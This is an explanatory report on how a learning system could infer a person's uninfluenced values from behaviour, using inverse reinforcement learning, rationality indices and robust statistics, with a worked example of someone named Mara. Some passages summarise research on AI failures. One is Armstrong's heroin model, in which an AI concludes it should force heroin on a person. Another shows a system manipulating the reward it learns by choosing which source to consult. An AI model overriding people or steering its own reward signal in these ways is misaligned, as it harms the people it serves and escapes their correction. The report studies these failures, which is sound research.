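# Inferring a person's sober values from most episodes or from a baseline state

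## Sober values, influenced behaviour and why observation alone cannot separate them

Inferring a person's sober values means using a record of their behaviour to work out what they value when free of some influence, such as a drug, social pressure, a craving, or an AI system that shapes their choices. Any system that learns what people want by watching them faces this problem, because the record mixes behaviour that expresses their values with behaviour that comes from the influence. A system that learns from the wrong part of the record will pursue what the influence led the person to do instead of what the person values.

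Suppose a log covers 100 of Mara's evenings. Each evening she either goes out and spends money or stays in and saves it. On some evenings she is under an influence that reverses the choice she would otherwise make. The log shows that she stayed in on 70 evenings and went out on 30, and an assistant that manages her budget has to infer from it which she wants.

"Sober" is a working label that covers much more than alcohol. The influence on Mara could be a prescribed drug, a group of friends, an urge to gamble, or an app that has learned how to get her out of the house. Her sober values are what she values when free of the influence in question, and people disagree about what that means. Someone who has taken medication for years may regard the medicated self as the real one, and a shy person may feel the same about who they are after two glasses of wine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*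 (2024) stresses that people construct their preferences, which leaves open whether a finished set of values exists for a learner to find.

### From behaviour to a reward function

The main technical approach is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation and action, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objective from its actions (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Economists have long done something very similar, called dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields have arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application Rawat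 and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function for routes that has 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A reward function is worth inferring because it applies to situations that the demonstrations (the recorded behaviour) never covered, and because it lets a system do better than the people it learned from. An assistant that only copied Mara would spend her money on 30 evenings in 100, including evenings she regrets.

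To get from actions to rewards, the learner needs an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Perfect choice is too strict, since people make mistakes. The usual replacement is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the person can expect from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′. The positive number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is near zero, choices are almost random, and as it grows, the best option gets nearly all the probability.

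With only two options, the formula implies that the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value. Mara's odds of saving are 70 to 30, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 0.85. If β is 1, the learner infers that saving is worth 0.85 units more to her than going out, which is a mild preference.

Rawat and Rust derive the same formula from different assumptions about the person. In the economists' version, people always pick their best option, and their choices only look random because the observer cannot see all their reasons. Mara's 30 evenings out could therefore have been slips, or each could have been the right choice for reasons the log leaves out. The estimate is the same either way, but an assistant should discourage slips and leave choices made for good reasons alone.

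Neither account allows much for an influence. Boltzmann errors are random, and serious ones are rare, whereas wine or a persuasive friend shifts choices in the same direction every time. One fix is to give different demonstrations different values of β. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) does roughly this for robots, fitting separate rationality settings to a person's unprompted demonstrations and to the ones they gave after being told what to attend to. The researchers could sort the demonstrations because they had given the instructions themselves. Nobody has sorted Mara's evenings, and three quite different histories would each produce, on average, the log she has.

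| History | Evenings free of the influence | Influenced evenings | Expected evenings of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara wants to save; the influence makes her spend | 75, saving on 90% | 25, saving on 10% | 67.5 + 2.5 = 70 |
| Mara wants to go out; the influence makes her save | 25, saving on 10% | 75, saving on 90% | 2.5 + 67.5 = 70 |
| Mara mildly prefers saving; no influence at all | 100, saving on 70% | none | 70 |

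If Mara is really a saver and something led her astray on 25 evenings, her preference is 2.2 (odds of nine to one), far stronger than the estimate of 0.85. If she really wants to go out, the estimate has the wrong sign.

Better records would help only partly. Suppose the log also noted wine, and showed that Mara went out on nearly all of the 25 evenings when she drank it and stayed at home on nearly all of the 75 when she didn't. That would rule out the history with no influence, but it would not decide between the other two. Perhaps wine makes a thrifty woman careless, or perhaps Mara grew up with anxious parents, feels guilty about every purchase, and needs a glass before she can do what she enjoys.

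### Why any reward function fits any behaviour

Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is long-known and fairly manageable. For example, adding the same constant to every reward changes no choice. Rawat and Rust describe a larger family of changes that also leave behaviour the same, such as adding a bonus when the person enters a state and subtracting it when they leave. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), richer data from the same environment never removes this ambiguity. However, Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the rewards up to a constant.

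All of that assumes the learner knows how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's biases, lapses and weaknesses. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a person if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly what the person does. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could teach it nothing.

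Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed behaviour. Without some assumption about the planner, a system that acts on its best guess cannot rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one. They compare this to Hume's point that no description of what is the case yields a conclusion about what ought to be without a further premise.

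Results of this kind usually lose their sting once the learner prefers simple explanations, and here they do not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three absurd pairs come out among the very simplest:

- Mara wants nothing at all, and her planner just runs through her habits.
- Mara wants exactly what she did on every evening, influenced or not, and her planner picks it each time.
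- Mara wants the opposite of everything she did, and her planner unfailingly picks the worst option.

Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair produces the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each absurd pair adds only a short instruction to the behaviour, so its complexity is close to the minimum. A sensible account must also specify which biases a person has and how strong they are. For instance, it must explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex than the absurd ones, and support this with qualitative arguments. The rest of the argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language. Counting running time as well as program length does not make simplicity favour the sensible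 account.

A fourth pair matters more for Mara. It reverses both signs in the sensible account, so that she wants the opposite of what that account holds and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour stays the same, and the description is two minus signs longer. In the Boltzmann formula, β and Q appear only as a product, so flipping the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Modellers exclude this pair by requiring β to be positive. That requirement is sound, but it assumes that people tend towards what they want, and this assumption does not come from data.

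Common-sense observations can rule out absurd accounts of what a person wants, but they do not settle Mara's case. A commenter on Armstrong's informal version of the argument gave the example of picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich when stabbing oneself was also possible. The commenter argued that this one observation rules out reward functions on which people want the reverse of what they do, and that a few more such tests should leave mostly harmless ones. Armstrong agreed that obvious constraints eliminate a great many candidates but denied that a few of them would leave a safe one. Mara makes sandwiches with knives and behaves sensibly nearly all the time, whether she is a saver whom wine leads astray or a sociable person whom guilt keeps at home. These two accounts differ only over which evenings to trust as evidence of her values.

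Armstrong's own example isolates this doubt. An agent presses one button over and over. When an outsider presses a third button, the agent switches to a second one, and it switches back if the outsider presses again. The outsider may have overridden what the agent wants, as coercive brain surgery would, or released it from a constraint, such as a tiresome social obligation, that had kept it from what it wanted. Or the agent's tastes may have changed, so that it acts on its real wants throughout. We know the agent's complete program, and it fits all three descriptions. The same three explanations remain open for Mara's evenings, with wine in place of the third button.

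Better prediction does not solve the problem either. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that even with unlimited computing power and a full table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task of extracting that person's goals would be far from solved. A perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces their mistakes. To do better, the system needs a theory of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano expects such a theory to be about as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate argue that better behavioural models from psychology can reduce the error but never eliminate it, and that even a slight mistake about some quantities, such as how steeply a person discounts the future, can badly distort the inferred rewards.

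### The heroin model

Armstrong had already shown in a blog post, *Heroin model*, online by September 2016, how a learner can go wrong by learning more. In his example, an AI can force heroin on a person or refrain, and the person's response falls on a five-step scale from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. A person forced to take heroin will desperately seek more, while a person left alone will moderately avoid it.

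At the start, the AI does not know this. It considers several utility functions, which serve as reward functions here. If the person strongly dislikes heroin, forcing it on them scores −2 and refraining scores +2. If they mildly dislike it, the scores are −1 and +1. If they strongly like it, the scores are +2 and −2. The AI also considers compound functions, in which the person's attitude depends on what the AI does. In one of these, the person strongly likes heroin after being forced to take it but mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise, so forcing scores +2 and refraining scores +1.

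The AI begins with a vague but correct idea that people think heroin is bad. It gives strong dislike and mild dislike a probability of 0.45 each and spreads the remaining 0.1 over everything else. Even if all of that remainder went to strong liking, the expected scores would be:

- forcing heroin: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15
- refraining: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

So the AI refrains. Now suppose it learns, before acting, exactly how people respond in both cases. It assumes that people are rational, and only the compound utility function on its list would make a rational person seek heroin desperately after being forced to take it and mildly avoid it otherwise. Forcing now scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the AI's perfect predictions lead it to the wrong decision, which is to force heroin on the person.

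The AI's mistake is in how it assumes wants lead to actions. If it instead assumed that forced heroin makes anyone seek more, whatever they value, the desperate seeking would not be evidence about the person's values, and only the mild avoidance would count. Under the same starting probabilities, mild dislike would then have a probability of at least 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82 per cent. Forcing would score no better than about −0.45, and refraining would score 1. Both assumptions predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so no observation could move the AI from the bad assumption to the good one.

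A commenter pointed out a gap in the model. The person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on them, so one cannot infer from their behaviour how the two branches of a compound utility function compare. If 1,000 were subtracted from the branch in which the AI forces heroin, a rational person would behave as before in both branches. But forcing would now score −998 and not forcing would score 1, so the AI would refrain. The AI's choice therefore depends on which version its starting assumptions favour. Armstrong replied that comparing utility functions always requires a procedure for putting them on a common scale, and that such a procedure might also work for the branches of a compound function. He added that he had first set the model up with reward signals, treating desperate seeking as evidence of high reward. The commenter asked why desperate seeking should be evidence that heroin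 feels good rather than that its absence feels terrible, and Armstrong conceded the point.

The objection weakens the prediction that the AI will force heroin on people, but it doesn't restore confidence in observation, because it reveals another quantity that behaviour doesn't determine and that somebody has to assume. The commenter proposed checking whether people try to bring the event about or prevent it when they have a say. In Mara's case, that would mean checking whether she buys the wine or pours it away. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide whether the values she has at the wine shop are the ones to trust.

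In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner may expect to gain from overriding the person even if it gives the convenient utility function only a small probability, provided that function is easy enough to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied a related failure, in which a system influences what it learns. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and asks the mother because banking is the easier way to collect reward. As a safeguard, they propose learning processes in which the true reward function depends only on facts outside the system's control. This would stop the child from influencing the answer by choosing which parent to ask, but it would not have protected the person in the heroin model,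 where the AI already treated human preferences as a fixed fact and misread them.

### Normative assumptions

To break these ties, a learner needs an assumption in addition to its observations. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* calls this a normative assumption and defines it as one that can distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same behaviour. One of his examples is that people's stated regrets are accurate. If Mara complains on the morning after a night out, a learner that assumes this can treat her complaint as evidence that the night out was a mistake, rather than only as one more thing she does. The assumption may be false, since people mislead others and themselves about what they regret, and the learner cannot tell from Mara's log whether it holds for her.

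People constantly make assumptions like this about one another, and they often agree. Almost everyone who watched Mara's friends wear her down until she came along would say she had not really wanted to go. Armstrong and Mindermann take such agreement as a sign that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, and hope that a small set of these would let a learner infer the rest from data. But they also cite evidence that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and that people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions.

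Two normative assumptions are simple enough to apply directly to a log like Mara's. Under the majority rule, the values a person expresses in most episodes count as their own, where an episode is a stretch of behaviour such as one evening. Under the baseline rule, the values a person expresses in a designated state, such as an evening without wine, count as their own.

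## The rule that most episodes show what a person values

The majority rule is appealing because the assistant can apply it without labeling Mara's evenings. It counts 70 evenings at home and 30 out, and concludes that she wants to save money.

To state the rule exactly, number the episodes from 1 to n, write vᵢ for the values that episode i expresses, and give the episode a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if every episode counts equally. A set of values V is then the person's own if

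(sum of wᵢ over the episodes where vᵢ = V) > ½ · (sum of wᵢ over all episodes)

At most one V can pass this test, and sometimes none does, as when someone divides their evenings equally among three pastimes. The argument for the rule has four premises:

- **M1.** One stable set of values governs the uninfluenced episodes.
- **M2.** Influenced episodes are a minority of the person's episodes.
- **M3.** The record samples the person's life fairly.
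- **M4.** There is a non-arbitrary way to count episodes.

If M1 is true, all the uninfluenced episodes express the same values, apart from ordinary slips. Given M2 and M3, those episodes make up most of the person's life and most of the record. Given M4, the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If the slips are rare enough, the values with a majority in the record are the person's sober values. The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether the premises are true.

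### Single acts vary, averages hardly move

People's behaviour varies so much from hour to hour that M1 can seem unworkable. The psychologist Fleeson describes a way to measure this variation in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*. Participants carry a pocket computer for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. The typical person's behaviour varied from occasion to occasion about as much as their emotions did, and more than average behaviour varied from person to person. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, differences between people accounted for only 16 to 26 per cent of the variance in such ratings.

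A person's averages are more stable. When Fleeson divided each person's ratings by week, one week's averages typically correlated with another's at about 0.9, among the highest correlations in psychology. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports week-to-week correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 for average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences. An observer can learn little about Mara from one evening but a good deal from a few weeks of evenings. This stability is the best evidence for pooling episodes.

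Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested whether people's average behaviour is stable only because their lives are, with the same job and the same friends every week. They brought 97 people into a controlled laboratory for 20 hour-long sessions each, and observers rated their behaviour. The averages were still highly consistent, with correlations of about 0.80, so the consistency came from the people rather than their situations.

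This supports M1 less than it seems to, because the studies measured behaviour and M1 is about values. If Mara regularly drinks wine on three evenings in ten, her weekly average will be very stable, but it will include her behaviour after drinking. Laboratory sessions remove the influence of a place or a group of friends, but not one she brings with her, such as a daily medicine. The correlations also describe groups, whereas *Idiographic Traits* reports that each person has a distinctive personality structure, which stays consistent over time for some people but not all.

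Fleeson also cites older research in which people's behaviour in one situation correlated with their behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. The most talkative person at a party is probably not the most talkative in a seminar. An average therefore depends on the mix of situations it covers, so it is important that the record be a fair sample.

### A minority in life and in the record

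M2 is plausible for many everyday influences. Wine wears off overnight, persuasive friends go home, and people have some power to avoid whatever makes them act against their own wishes. But the rule fails when half or more of a person's episodes are influenced, which can happen with long-term medication, habitual company or addiction.

M2 is also harder to check than it looks, because an evening with wine isn't necessarily an influenced one. If guilt keeps Mara at home, the influenced evenings are the ones without wine, so M2 is partly a normative assumption.

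M3 is easier to check, since someone can compare the log with Mara's calendar. A log is most likely to be fair if it runs all the time, but many logs don't. If the assistant sees only card payments, it will notice all 30 evenings out, but an evening at home only when Mara orders something, which might be one time in three. The record would then show 30 evenings out and about 23 at home, even though Mara still spends most evenings at home.

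### More than two options

Economists face a similar problem. Standard theory holds that people choose according to a single ranking of their options, but real choices almost always contain contradictions. Dean (2015) points out in *Testing for Rationality* that one contradiction is enough to make a whole data set fail the test for consistency. Economists have therefore looked for ways to measure how far a set of choices is from consistency, and some of these methods also identify the ranking that best fits the choices.

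The Houtman–Maks index, from 1985, is the size of the largest subset of choices that a single ranking can explain. To compute it, one discards as few choices as possible until the rest are consistent. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, propose the swaps index, which also takes account of how bad each inconsistent choice was:

I(f) = min over P of Σ f(A, a) · (number of options in A that P ranks above a)

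Here A is the menu of available options, a is the option the person chose, and f(A, a) is the share of all observations in which they chose a from A. P is a candidate ranking. The ranking with the lowest total is the estimate of what the person prefers.

With only two options, both methods give the same answer as the majority rule. If Mara prefers saving, 30 of her evenings are inconsistent with that preference, each by one swap, and if she prefers going out, 70 are.

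The methods can disagree when there are three options. Suppose a more detailed log covers 20 evenings. On 13 of them, Mara could stay at home, have dinner with friends or go to a casino. On the other seven, decorators were working in her flat, so she had to go out.

| Options available | Home | Dinner | Casino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, dinner, casino | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Dinner, casino | – | 3 | 4 |

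Only two rankings are serious candidates, and both put home at the top.

| Ranking | Evenings to discard | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Home, dinner, casino | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | (4 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (4 × 1) = 10 |
| Home, casino, dinner | 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 | (4 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (3 × 1) = 12 |

The Houtman–Maks method ranks the casino above dinner for Mara, because that ranking explains 12 evenings instead of 11. The swaps method ranks dinner above the casino. They disagree because of the five evenings when she could have stayed at home and went out anyway. All five are mistakes under either ranking, so they don't affect how the Houtman–Maks method ranks dinner and the casino. The swaps method also takes into account where she went on those evenings, and she went to dinner on four of the five.

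Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index recovers a person's true ranking if, for every pair of options, the person chose the better one more often than the worse one when both were available. This favours the swaps method over the Houtman–Maks index, which has no such guarantee. The proof starts from the fact that any wrong ranking must contain two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the count only on occasions when both were available and the person chose one of them, by one swap each time. Since the person chose the better option more often, the total falls. Repeating the step leads to the true ranking.

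The theorem's condition holds for several common models of error, including random-utility models such as the Boltzmann model. It can fail when people overlook options, since someone may rarely choose a good option that they rarely notice. Lu and Netzer extend the theorem to consumer choice among infinitely many possible bundles of goods, and also find that some models of interest violate the condition it needs.

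In practice, the two indices usually give similar measures of a person's inconsistency. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both to an experiment in which 128 people, aged 7, 11 or 21, chose from 11 menus. Seventy were perfectly consistent. Among the rest, the rank correlation between the indices was 0.97. For one of the exceptions, removing only two choices made the others consistent, but those two were serious enough to require five swaps.

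None of this helps establish the premises. The theorem assumes that Mara chooses what she really prefers more often than the alternative, which is what M1, M2 and M3 were supposed to show. Apesteguia and Ballester also suggest that a low score on their index lends credibility to the ranking it yields. That is reasonable when mistakes are scattered, but misleading when they come from a steady influence. If wine led Mara to go out on 95 of 100 evenings, and she stayed in on the five when it had no influence, the index would be only 0.05, but the ranking would put going out above staying in because of the wine.

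### What to count

The best argument for M4 is that some units for counting episodes match how long an influence lasts. If Mara makes five purchases after one bottle of wine, all five have the same cause, so counting them separately is like counting one witness five times. The wine wears off overnight, so an evening seems the right unit.

To test this with the simplest history, suppose Mara was under the influence on all 30 evenings out and on none of the 70 at home. A count of evenings favors saving by 70 to 30. But people make more decisions on a night out. If she makes five choices on each influenced evening and two on each sober one, the influenced choices outnumber the sober ones by 150 to 140. Counting hours or money gives further answers, shown here with invented but ordinary figures.

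| Unit | Per influenced evening | Per sober evening | Influenced total | Sober total | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenings | 1 | 1 | 30 | 70 | Saving |
| Choices | 5 | 2 | 150 | 140 | Going out |
| Waking hours | 6 | 4 | 180 | 280 | Saving |
| Money spent or saved | £60 | £20 | £1,800 | £1,400 | Going out |

With 70 sober evenings for every 30 influenced ones, the majority switches from sober to influenced if an influenced evening contains more than about 2.3 times as many of the units being counted. Drink and shopping apps both tend to multiply small decisions, so counting by choices favours the influence for a reason unrelated to what Mara values. The count also depends on how the software logs a choice, since adding a confirmation screen doubles the number of choices without changing what she does. Counting by hours has the opposite fault of giving decisions too little weight,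 because an evening asleep in front of the television outweighs the ten minutes in which she signed a lease.

That example suggests weighting each choice by what is at stake, which is probably the most attractive option in principle. But how much is at stake for Mara depends on what she values, which the assistant is still trying to work out. Money could serve as a substitute, but Apesteguia and Ballester object that monetary value need not match a person's welfare. They examine an older index by the economist Hal Varian, which weights each inconsistent choice by the share of income a person would have to lose before they could no longer afford the better options. When there are two options, this index recovers the true preference only if the weight on wrong choices, divided by the weight on right ones, is no more than the number of right choices divided by the number of wrong ones. For Mara,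 that limit is again 70/30.

Economists have mostly left the weights to the analyst. Apesteguia and Ballester define a general version of their index that allows a different weight for each kind of inconsistency, for use when the analyst knows something about the options beyond the choices themselves. Dean describes a modified Houtman–Maks index that also takes the weights as an input and proposes no particular way of setting them. M4 is therefore safest when every unit gives the same result, as when evenings, choices, hours and money all favour saving. When the units disagree, as they do here, someone has to choose one, and the log alone isn't enough to settle that choice.

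### One set of values or several

M1 also assumes that a person has a single set of values. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, notes that anyone who builds a model to recover preferences from choices must first decide whether the person has one ranking or a "conglomerate" of several.

Green and Hojman (2015) develop the second possibility in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*. In their model, a person holds several rankings at once, each with a certain strength, and a vote among them determines every choice. The only substantial restriction on the voting rule is that a winning option must still win if it moves up in some of the rankings and the other options keep their order.

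In one of their examples, a person divides a dollar with someone else. She can keep all of it, keep three quarters, or split it evenly. Offered any two of these, she keeps as much as she can, but offered all three, she keeps three quarters. No single ranking explains this, but a selfish ranking with a strength of 0.6 and an egalitarian one with a strength of 0.4 can explain it together. With two options, the stronger, selfish ranking determines the choice. With three, suppose an option gets 1 point for coming first in a ranking, 0.7 for second and nothing for last, multiplied by that ranking's strength. Keeping everything scores 0.6, splitting evenly scores 0.4, and keeping three quarters, which is second in both rankings, scores 0.7 and wins.

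The model's flexibility is also its weakness, because without further limits a person's choices do not determine their selves. Green and Hojman prove that almost every voting rule of this kind can reproduce any pattern of choices, given suitable rankings and strengths. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, similarly find that such models typically have no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves. With three options and only two rankings, for example, Green and Hojman's model cannot produce choices that go round in a circle. Because many sets of rankings can otherwise fit the same choices, an earlier paper, Green and Hojman (2007), *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, considers every set that fits and calculates only upper and lower bounds on how much a change would benefit the person.

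Mara's log fits the voting model awkwardly. If the rankings had fixed strengths, say 0.7 for one that favours saving and 0.3 for one that favours going out, saving would win every two-way vote and she would never go out. The strengths must therefore change from one evening to the next to produce her 30 evenings out. Perhaps wine changes them, but then the assistant has to decide which strengths are really hers. It can't just exclude the ranking that wine strengthens, because the model treats all of a person's rankings alike apart from their strength.

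### Oranges after a week of apples

A person with one stable set of values can still make different choices, because what they want properly depends on the circumstances. Suppose Mara eats an apple every day from Monday to Saturday and an orange on Sunday, because by then she is bored with apples. Under the majority rule she prefers apples, and an assistant that stocked her kitchen by this rule would buy only apples. Both indices would count Sunday's orange as a mistake, although it expresses her values as well as the apples do.

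Asking her on Monday might not help either, since she may not foresee that she will be bored. This is a good reason to observe people over a long period. But reducing those observations to a single preference causes problems for the assistant.

The natural remedy is to include the circumstances in the description of the choice. Mara then consistently prefers an orange after six days of apples and an apple otherwise. Dean gives a similar example, in which someone ranks an umbrella above a bicycle when it rains and below it when it doesn't. These choices look irrational to an observer who can't see the weather. One way to handle such cases is to find the smallest number of rankings that together account for every choice, with only one ranking applying on each occasion. That number is two for the fruit, the umbrella and Mara's original log.

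This remedy saves M1, but it also makes every choice consistent if the circumstances are described finely enough, since no two occasions are exactly alike. Drinking wine is a circumstance too, so "an orange after a week of apples" and "a night out after a bottle of wine" have the same form. Nothing in the record shows that the first is a preference to respect and the second a distortion to correct. Most people would say that boredom with apples gives Mara a reason to choose an orange, whereas wine only makes her careless. They may well be right, but they would be relying on a view about boredom and wine, not on the number of Sundays in the log.

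Values can also change permanently. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish between wanting something different because one has learned something new and a fundamental change in what one wants, and they argue that both happen. In a longer log, Mara might go out on 200 evenings, then decide she wants a house and stay in for the next 100. If she has merely learned what houses cost, her deeper aims may not have changed. If she has come to care about different things, M1 is false for the log as a whole. Either way, the majority rule implies that she wants to go out, and it will keep implying this until she has spent another 100 evenings at home. A shorter log would reflect the change sooner, but one bad month could then outweigh everything else she had done.

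## How much influenced behaviour an estimate can absorb

The majority rule requires only that influenced episodes be a minority of the log. That minority could be 2 per cent or 49 per cent, and a method that works at 2 per cent may fail badly at 49. Robust statistics, which deals with data when an unknown part of it is bad, has ways to calculate how much influence an assistant can tolerate in Mara's log.

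### Huber's contamination model

The usual starting point is a model that John Tukey and Peter Huber developed in the early 1960s. It assumes that the observer's data come from a mixture:

F_ε = (1 − ε) · F + ε · H

F is the distribution of the good data, H is the distribution of the bad data, and ε, the contamination fraction, is the share of the data that is bad. The observer wants to learn about F but sees only the mixture. The model assumes nothing about H, as Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) stress in *Cellwise Outliers*. For Mara, F describes her behaviour on evenings free of the influence and H describes her behaviour on the others, whether the cause is wine, guilt or an app.

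The most common version also requires ε to be below one half. It therefore defines the good data as the larger part, which makes it a statistical form of the majority rule. If guilt is what keeps Mara at home, a method built on this version will wrongly treat the contamination as F.

### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose Mara saves £18, £19, £20, £21 and £22 on five evenings. The mean and the median are both £20. If she instead loses £478 at a casino on the last evening, the mean falls to −£80, but the median falls only to £19. A larger loss would lower the mean further, without limit, and leave the median at £19. Shifting the median without limit would require changing three of the five evenings.

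The breakdown point turns this comparison into a number. It is the smallest contamination fraction that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. Frank Hampel introduced it in his doctoral thesis of 1968, and David Donoho and Peter Huber gave the version for finite samples in 1983. For a sample x of n observations and an estimator T, it is

ε* = the smallest m/n for which replacing m observations can move T as far as one likes from T(x)

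For the mean, ε* is 1/n, since one bad observation can move it without limit. For the median it is about one half. In his *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) recalls wanting to know how far one could move from an ideal model before the estimate went to infinity. He already had a tool for measuring the effect of very small contamination and needed to know where it stopped being useful.

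A high breakdown point doesn't make an estimate accurate. The median in the example moved by £1 after one bad evening and would have moved by £2 after a second. In *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, Lecué and Lerasle (2017) propose a stricter measure, the number of bad observations an estimator can tolerate before it becomes less accurate than it would be on clean data. Mara's assistant needs both this number and the breakdown point, because it can do harm even with an estimate that is merely too weak.

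### Why the limit is one half

No translation-equivariant estimator of a typical value does better than the median on this measure. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding the same amount to every observation, say £10, raises the estimate by that amount. Both the mean and the median have this property.

The version of the proof in Oja (2005), *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, begins by splitting a clean sample with an even number of observations in half.

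1. Make sample B by raising every number in the first half by c and leaving the second half alone.
2. Make sample C by lowering every number in the second half by c and leaving the first half alone.
3. B is the same as C with every number raised by c, so T(B) = T(C) + c.
4. Each of B and C differs from the clean sample in only half its observations. If replacing half the data could never move the estimate by more than some amount R, then T(B) and T(C) would both lie within R of the clean estimate, and so within 2R of each other.
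5. But they are c apart, and c can be as large as one likes. So no such R exists.

B contains two clusters of equal size and the same shape, a distance c apart, and nothing in the data shows which one is genuine. An estimator that picks the lower cluster is wrong by c if that cluster is the contamination. The limit is slightly higher for samples with an odd number of observations, which is why the median of five needed three replacements. The exact bound is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n.

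Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, extend the argument from adding a constant to other transformations of the data, but their main point is that the limit depends on the symmetry requirement. They know of no problem where anyone has shown a limit below 1 for a class of sensible estimators without using equivariance. Without that requirement, the limit no longer holds. An estimator that always answers "£20" never breaks down. Neither does one that computes the mean and then cuts it off at plus or minus n, which is also perfectly accurate in large clean samples. Someone who knows beforehand that the answer must lie in a certain range can use that to get a breakdown point of 1.

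The symmetry can also fail in the data. Davies and Gather compare two samples of six numbers. The first is 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, together with the same three numbers raised by a large amount. The second is the same except that the raised 1.5 is 0.01 higher. Every translation-equivariant estimator must fail on the first sample, but one can build an equivariant estimator that doesn't fail on the second, because its two clusters differ slightly in shape. They also describe a realistic case, in which a few observations lie almost exactly on a straight line and the other 99 per cent are noise. An observer may well find the line. In the same way, an assistant might pick out Mara's sober evenings even if they were rare, provided they resembled one another closely and the influenced ones had nothing in common. But wine and persuasive friends tend to push in one direction, so the influenced evenings resemble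 one another too.

### Bounded rewards and reversed preferences

A reward function is usually bounded. If an assistant scores everything between −1 and 1, no amount of contamination can make the score arbitrarily wrong, so by the original definition the estimate never breaks down. *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (He, 2005) expresses suspicion of any announced breakdown point of 1, and advises following the spirit of the definition by finding how much contamination makes an estimate useless. It suggests that for a method that sorts cases into classes, useless might mean doing no better than a random guess.

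Mara's log also falls outside the theorem because her choices are yes-or-no, so they cannot be shifted by a constant. The only natural transformation is to swap the labels "save" and "go out". Davies and Gather discuss this case. The bound of one half no longer applies, because swapping twice restores the original labels, so repeated swaps cannot push the estimate towards infinity.

Statisticians disagree about what should replace the original definition of breakdown. Genton and Lucas, in their *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), hold that an estimate has broken down when it no longer carries information about the clean data. In their example, each value in a series depends on the one before. A single huge outlier drives the usual estimate of that dependence to zero, in the middle of the permitted range, which makes the estimate worthless. Davies and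 Gather object, in their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), that an estimate should be judged by its distance from the truth. They imagine a law that makes German insurers assume every man lives to 75. That figure contains no information from any data set, but the insurers could tolerate it, whereas a required figure of 65 would ruin them.

Davies and Gather have the stronger argument when an assistant acts on its estimate. An assistant that wrongly concludes that Mara is indifferent between saving and going out will probably leave her alone, but one that gets her preference backwards will work against her. Werner (2021) makes the same judgement about ranking methods in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, arguing that an inverted ranking is worse than a random one. He defines breakdown as the smallest share of bad data that can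 reverse the sign of every relevant coefficient and so invert the ranking.

None of these statisticians was writing about people under an influence. Applying their ideas to Mara's case, with a reversed preference as the failure to guard against, is original to this report. All the figures for her below are also original and do not come from published results.

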